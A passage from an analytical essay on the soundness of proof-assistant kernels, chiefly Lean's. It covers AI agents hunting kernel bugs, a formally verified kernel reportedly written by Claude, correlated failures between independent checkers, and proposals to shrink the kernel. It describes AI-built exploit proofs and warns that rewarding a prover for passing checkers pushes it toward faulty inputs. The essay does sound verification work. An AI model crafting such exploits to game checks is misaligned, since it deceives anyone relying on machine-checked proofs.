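Compilers have far more code than a proof assistant's kernel, and solvers contain elaborate search procedures that a kernel doesn't need, so their bug counts can't be used to estimate how many faults remain in Lean. When judging proof checkers, a solver's crash also matters less than a wrong answer, because a checker that crashes hasn't accepted anything. BCF's checker is closer in size and purpose to a kernel, but it was new and logicians had not spent years examining it, so its rate of thirteen bugs in 5,000 lines should not be applied to HOL Light.

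The tools also differ in how clearly their correct behavior is defined. Fixed-width arithmetic has an exact standard definition, and Cai and colleagues had a checker proven to follow it. When the old checker accepted a step and theirs rejected it, they could work out by hand whether the step was valid. Lean's developers have little besides the official kernel to check an answer against. Fuzzing two Lean checkers against each other might produce thousands of disagreements that an expert has to settle one at a time.

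A fuzzer is also a poor stand-in for an AI agent. It can run millions of tests an hour but doesn't understand the code, so it finds shallow faults quickly and may never build an input that needs several unusual parts at once. An agent can read the source, notice a missing check and write the one declaration that exploits it. When Cai and colleagues used AI tools to audit the C code against their specification, the audit exposed faults that 64 million mutations had not. Random fuzzing of a kernel therefore probably understates what an agent can reach.

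Lean's developers could avoid some of these problems by repeating the compiler study on Lean. They would run the kernel on Mathlib and on a large collection of AI-written proofs, and log how often each check added by the 2026 fixes ran and how often it failed. No check should fail on Mathlib, since the repaired kernel accepts the whole library, but the number of runs would show how close people had come to each fault.

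Marcozzi and colleagues could write exact trigger conditions for only 19 percent of the fuzzer-found compiler bugs, because the fixes were often too complicated. A missing check in a kernel has a simpler condition, which is that the check added by the fix fails. The experiment would cover only known faults, but it would replace the invented values of p_i and q_i with measured ones in those few regions.

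## Evidence that does not depend on who wrote the proof

A mathematical proof that a checker is sound covers every input, whereas libraries, bug reports and fuzzing runs give evidence only about inputs that somebody has tried. The proof shows that b_i, the chance of a wrongful acceptance, is zero in every region, so P_human(B) and P_machine(B) are both zero, whatever people and machines submit.

Lean has included such a checker since version 4.35.0, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1* (2026) dates to October 12, 2026. The checker is too new for the 3/n rule to justify much confidence in it, but its guarantee doesn't depend on how much it has been used.

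### A kernel with a consistency proof

The checker, con-leche, is a Lean kernel written in Lean, with a proof that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory. According to de Moura, Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under close supervision by Breitner. The proof follows a model of Lean's logic that Carneiro built earlier.

A model assigns a set to every type and assigns each term a member of its type's set. `Nat` gets the set of natural numbers. A true statement gets a set with one member and a false statement gets the empty set, so a proof is assigned a member of its statement's set. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set, which has none. This holds whether a mathematician typed the proof, a metaprogram built it or somebody forged an export file. For the same reason, con-leche has to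 reject an axiom that states `False`, although the official kernel would accept one.

No library of valid proofs can expose a missing check, but trying to prove this theorem can, because the missing check leaves a gap in the argument. Claude had to interpret every part of an accepted declaration in the model, and an ill-typed expression has no interpretation there. De Moura makes the same point about lean4lean, whose developers would have run into the phantom-parameter bug if they had finished verifying how it handles inductive types.

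The theorem covers only what con-leche accepts, so a program that rejected every file would also satisfy it. Ordinary tests are still needed to show that con-leche is useful, and Mathlib's valid proofs are well suited to that. con-leche accepts all of Mathlib. In October de Moura reported that it executed 69% as many instructions as the official kernel and finished in about 100 seconds on eight threads. In the Lean Kernel Arena's late-November round it took 17.0 minutes of processor time, compared with 33.7 for the official kernel. Of the 247 tests with an agreed answer, it got 238 right and declined the other nine.

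The theorem also doesn't quite establish that con-leche follows Lean's rules. It would still hold if con-leche accepted a statement that is true in the model but doesn't follow from Lean's axioms. This matters little for statements about whole numbers, because the whole numbers in the model are the ordinary ones. For example, if the Collatz conjecture is true, con-leche cannot accept a disproof of it.

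### What the proof still takes for granted

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so the proof has to assume that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Carneiro's model used the standard axioms plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations. The model needs them to represent Lean's hierarchy of type levels. A contradiction in that theory would be a much bigger problem for mathematics than a kernel bug.

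An AI wrote the long proof of a difficult theorem, and the official Lean kernel checked it. This makes the argument partly circular, because until August the kernel had faults that AI-built files could exploit. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero wrote in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (May 2026) that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because the Lean kernel checks every proof. Two months later, Kumar's Collatz file provided a counterexample to that claim.

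Other checkers can reduce this doubt. The Arena's tests include a 669-megabyte export of con-leche, which 27 of the 36 checkers accept, including nanoda and lean4lean. Assuming the export contains the consistency proof, all 27 would have had to accept an invalid proof for the error to go unnoticed. One of the 27 is con-leche itself, but its acceptance is weak evidence because an unsound checker might well accept an invalid proof of its own soundness.

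People also have to read the theorem. Lean's reference manual warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one. Here, readers have to confirm that the formal definitions of "accepts" and "model" mean what they should.

The proof is about con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the machine code that Lean's compiler makes from it, along with Lean's runtime and large-number library. The reference-count overflow that Lean's developers fixed in August was in that runtime. Only kernels built without the runtime were certain to be unaffected, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), and con-leche is built with the runtime.

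There is some evidence that the remaining faults will be outside what the proofs cover. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes using an AI agent to fuzz a verified compression library. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent still found no memory faults in the verified code. It did find two bugs, including the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, and jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes that author's conclusion that both were outside what the proofs covered.

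To guard against such faults, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, which runs without Lean's compiler or runtime. Aeneas, one of the tools that Klaus and colleagues used, converts Rust code into Lean, which let Breitner prove there that con-ron refines con-leche's checking algorithm. con-ron therefore accepts only what the algorithm would accept, so the consistency theorem applies to it too. con-ron is also faster, checking Mathlib in 9.55 minutes.

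A false proof that exploits a bug in Lean's compiler would pass both kernels only if Rust's compiler had a matching bug, which de Moura considers very unlikely. But running both kernels adds no protection against a mistake in the theorem's statement, because con-ron's guarantee depends on the same theorem. That guarantee also requires trust in Aeneas's translation, and any checker needs a working processor.

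When developers change an ordinary kernel, part of its record of clean use no longer applies. Changes to con-leche require repairs to its proof, which developers can make before anyone uses the new version. Breitner is already repairing the proof as con-leche receives the changes from Adjedj's ongoing renovation of the official kernel.

### lean4lean and Candle

lean4lean has a more demanding goal than con-leche. Carneiro is writing out Lean's typing rules formally and proving that the program follows them, which would rule out accepting a statement that is merely true in the model. The 2026 version of Carneiro's paper reports basic theorems about the rules and proofs for some representative parts of the checker. Inductive types are the largest gap. lean4lean can check them, but Carneiro had not yet specified which computation rules a valid declaration may add to the logic.

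In October de Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to be finished within a few months. Because lean4lean closely follows the official C++ kernel, a completed proof would be good evidence that the kernel's algorithm is sound, though the C++ code could still implement it incorrectly. The unfinished work has already exposed one soundness bug in Lean's kernel.

HOL Light has a verified version called Candle, which Paulson describes on Machine Logic as "the ultimate" choice for soundness. Candle runs on CakeML, an ML compiler with its own proof of correctness, so Candle's soundness theorem extends to the machine code. Unlike con-leche, Candle therefore doesn't need a second implementation to guard against compiler bugs. Lean's developers want to verify parts of their compiler too.

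### When two checkers fail together

Readers can also run several checkers and believe a proof only if all of them accept it. If F1 and F2 are the events that two checkers wrongly accept an input, then:

```text
P(both fail) = P(F1) × P(F2) + Cov(F1, F2)
```

The covariance is zero if the checkers fail independently and positive if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose each wrongly accepts one input in 10,000. With zero covariance, both fail on one input in 100 million. Now suppose that all the failures occur in one region, which receives one input in 1,000, and that each checker independently fails on a tenth of the inputs there. Each checker's failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but they fail together on one input in 100,000, a thousand times as often as with zero covariance. This can happen even if the two programs share no code, as long as the same kind of input is hard for both.

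Lean's stuck-type fault seems to be an example. The official kernel is written in C++ and nanoda in Rust, yet both accepted the same bogus proof. Lean also has little written specification, so someone writing a new checker who is unsure about a rule is likely to look at what the official kernel does.

Checkers that share code are even more likely to fail together, as lean4lean's copy of the phantom-parameter fault showed. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental copy of nanoda that skips some comparisons to save time. Any fault in the code it kept would affect both programs, so running both is a poor substitute for running two unrelated checkers.

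Of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs, the Rust checker nanoclo wrongly accepts two and the C++ checker lazylean accepts three. If they failed independently, both would accept about one invalid proof in 1,600. But lazylean accepts both of the proofs that nanoclo accepts, so the joint rate is about one in 49. Four other checkers also accept one of those two proofs. The Arena's tests target known weak points, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use, but they show how far off the assumption of independence can be.

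Agreement between two checkers is weaker evidence when a search keeps only the proofs that pass. In the example with one difficult region, a bad proof that has already passed the first checker has a 1 in 10 chance of passing the second, not 1 in 10,000. An agent that knows both programs doesn't need to rely on chance. Kumar's file exploited two unrelated faults. The old nanoda wrongly accepted a certain expression, and the file put that expression in the one place the official kernel did not check. Training a prover by rewarding it for passing both checkers would push it toward such inputs.

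The best second checker is therefore one that would fail for different reasons. A false proof can get past con-ron only through something its theorem does not cover, such as a compiler bug, while nanoda's most likely faults are mistakes in its checking code. Their failures should be much less correlated than those of two checkers that both use unverified code for nested types.

### Whether a second checker has ever caught anything

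On July 30, 2026, five days after Kumar published the Collatz file, Paulson wrote on Machine Logic that he did not know of "a single instance where an independent proof checker detected a soundness error" that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proof terms for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start either. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every mistake found in Selsam's first AI search of the kernel.

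Paulson and de Moura may mean different things by detecting an error. Selsam's search found those faults, and nanoda rejected the exploits. Neither de Moura's August 1 post nor the release notes describe a bug that was discovered because nanoda rejected a proof that Lean had accepted. The Collatz file wasn't discovered that way either, since the old nanoda had accepted it. If detecting an error means being the first to reveal it, these cases don't contradict Paulson. The bug that Carneiro found comes closest, but it was discovered through verifying lean4lean, not through a disagreement over a submitted proof.

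Someone deciding whether to believe a machine's proof mainly needs the second checker to reject bad proofs, and nanoda did this well.

| Fault in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters | Accepted by the old version, through another bug | Had the same fault |
| Selsam's first search | Caught all six | Not stated |
| Cached equality tests | Caught both exploits | Not stated |
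| Stuck types | Accepted | Believed to be unaffected |
| Reference counts | Unaffected | Runs on the same runtime |

Paulson may have been right on July 30 even by this standard, but de Moura's report two days later gave counterexamples. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz file. nanoda now rejects all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs, including those that use stuck types.

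In the slides *Lean*, de Moura states that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. So far, they seem to have exposed more faults in the newer checkers, several of which fail tests that the official kernel passes. Disagreements can also be false alarms. lean4lean rejects seven valid tests, including a 1.5-gigabyte proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations of fluid flow that con-leche and nanoda both accept. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean also checks Lean's built-in definitions against expected ones, so its verdict can depend on which version of Lean it was built for.

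Paulson's complaint about the size of proof terms matters more as machines write longer proofs. Mathlib is easy to check a second time, but a 50-million-line development is already too large for the current export tools, so a second checker is hardest to use on the proofs that most need one.

### Refusing more inputs

Lean's developers can also make the kernel reject all input in certain regions, as the limits on number size and recursion depth do. This sets b_i to zero in those regions, but the kernel then also rejects any valid proofs there.

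A more targeted restriction, in version 4.34.0, makes the kernel enforce the elaborator's rule that a new type must keep the same parameters throughout its own declaration. This doesn't affect people who write ordinary source. If the developers added restrictions until the kernel accepted only what the elaborator could produce, metaprograms could no longer get anything past the kernel that ordinary source couldn't. The record on human-written proofs would then be more relevant to machine proofs, although machines could still submit rare but permitted inputs much more often than people do.

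Some declarations that break this rule may be harmless. The Arena has a test with such a declaration and accepts either verdict. The official kernel and con-leche reject the declaration, while nanoda and lean4lean accept it.

De Moura rejects restricting metaprogramming because an attacker has other ways around the elaborator. The kernel should instead reject bad declarations by itself, in a separate process, and de Moura considers this isolation one of the main advantages of proof terms. Anyone who receives a proof term can check it without running the code that built it, so users can write whatever metaprograms they like.

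Hanson's malformed number supports the case for isolation, since the exploit stopped working once Comparator exported the proof.

De Moura's objection applies to an attacker who can choose any route into Lean. A company training a prover can restrict it to ordinary source without metaprograms. This would keep the prover away from the inputs that triggered most of the 2026 faults, though it wouldn't make the kernel any sounder. The company would still need the kernel to be right about everything the prover can submit, and a reliable way to recognize metaprograms in source text.

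### Taking inductive types out of the kernel

Paulson would make the kernel smaller by deriving inductive types outside it, as HOL Light and Isabelle do. Paulson, borrowing from Bertrand Russell, calls this "honest toil", as opposed to the "theft" of postulating what one wants.

Trees whose nodes hold lists of trees illustrate the derivation. For any set X, let Φ(X) be the set of all nodes that hold a finite list of members of X. Enlarging X never removes anything from Φ(X), so Φ is monotone. By a standard theorem, Φ has a least fixed point, the smallest set X for which Φ(X) = X, and this set is the type of trees. The principle of induction follows because the set is the smallest: if a node has a property whenever all its subtrees do, then every tree has that property.

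The same method fails for the paradoxical type `Bad`, whose constructor takes a function from `Bad` to `False`. For this type, Φ(X) is the set of functions from X to the empty set. That set has one element if X is empty and none otherwise, so no X satisfies Φ(X) = X. HOL Light's kernel needs no special rule against `Bad`, because nobody can prove the theorem that would create it. A bug in the code for inductive types might make a valid declaration fail, but it couldn't produce a contradiction unless the kernel's basic rules were also faulty.

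Recursive functions take more work. Isabelle's tools choose an ordering in which no value has an endless chain of smaller values below it, then prove by induction that a function with the desired equations exists. Paulson did something similar for an early dependent type theory in the 1980s. He later saw a paper describe the result as an extension of the theory, although his aim had been to avoid extending it.

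Paulson is unsure why dependent type theories put recursion in the kernel and guesses that the reason is technical. Much of the reason is that the kernel has to compute. Lean must treat a list of length 2 + 2 as a list of length 4 without a proof, so its kernel must be able to evaluate the addition. If recursion were only a derived theorem, users would have to cite an equation whenever they used one such type in place of the other. It would be easier to move only nested types out of Lean's kernel, because the elaborator could translate them into simpler inductive types that the kernel already supports.

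Lean's history is evidence for a smaller kernel. Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. To improve speed, Lean 4 added nested inductive types, built-in projections and arithmetic on large numbers to the kernel, and soundness bugs followed. For example, the phantom-parameter fault was in the code for nested types, and the stuck-type fault bypassed a guard on projections.

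Lean 3's clean record came from human use, before AI agents started searching kernels for faults. As with Lean 4, that record is weak evidence of how Lean 3 would have fared against them. The same is true of HOL Light's record. Paulson recommends HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, but Stérin's agents, which attacked Rocq and three Lean checkers in March, did not attack HOL Light. The main reason to trust HOL Light's kernel is that it has so little code to get wrong, and Candle adds a soundness proof that also covers machine-made inputs.
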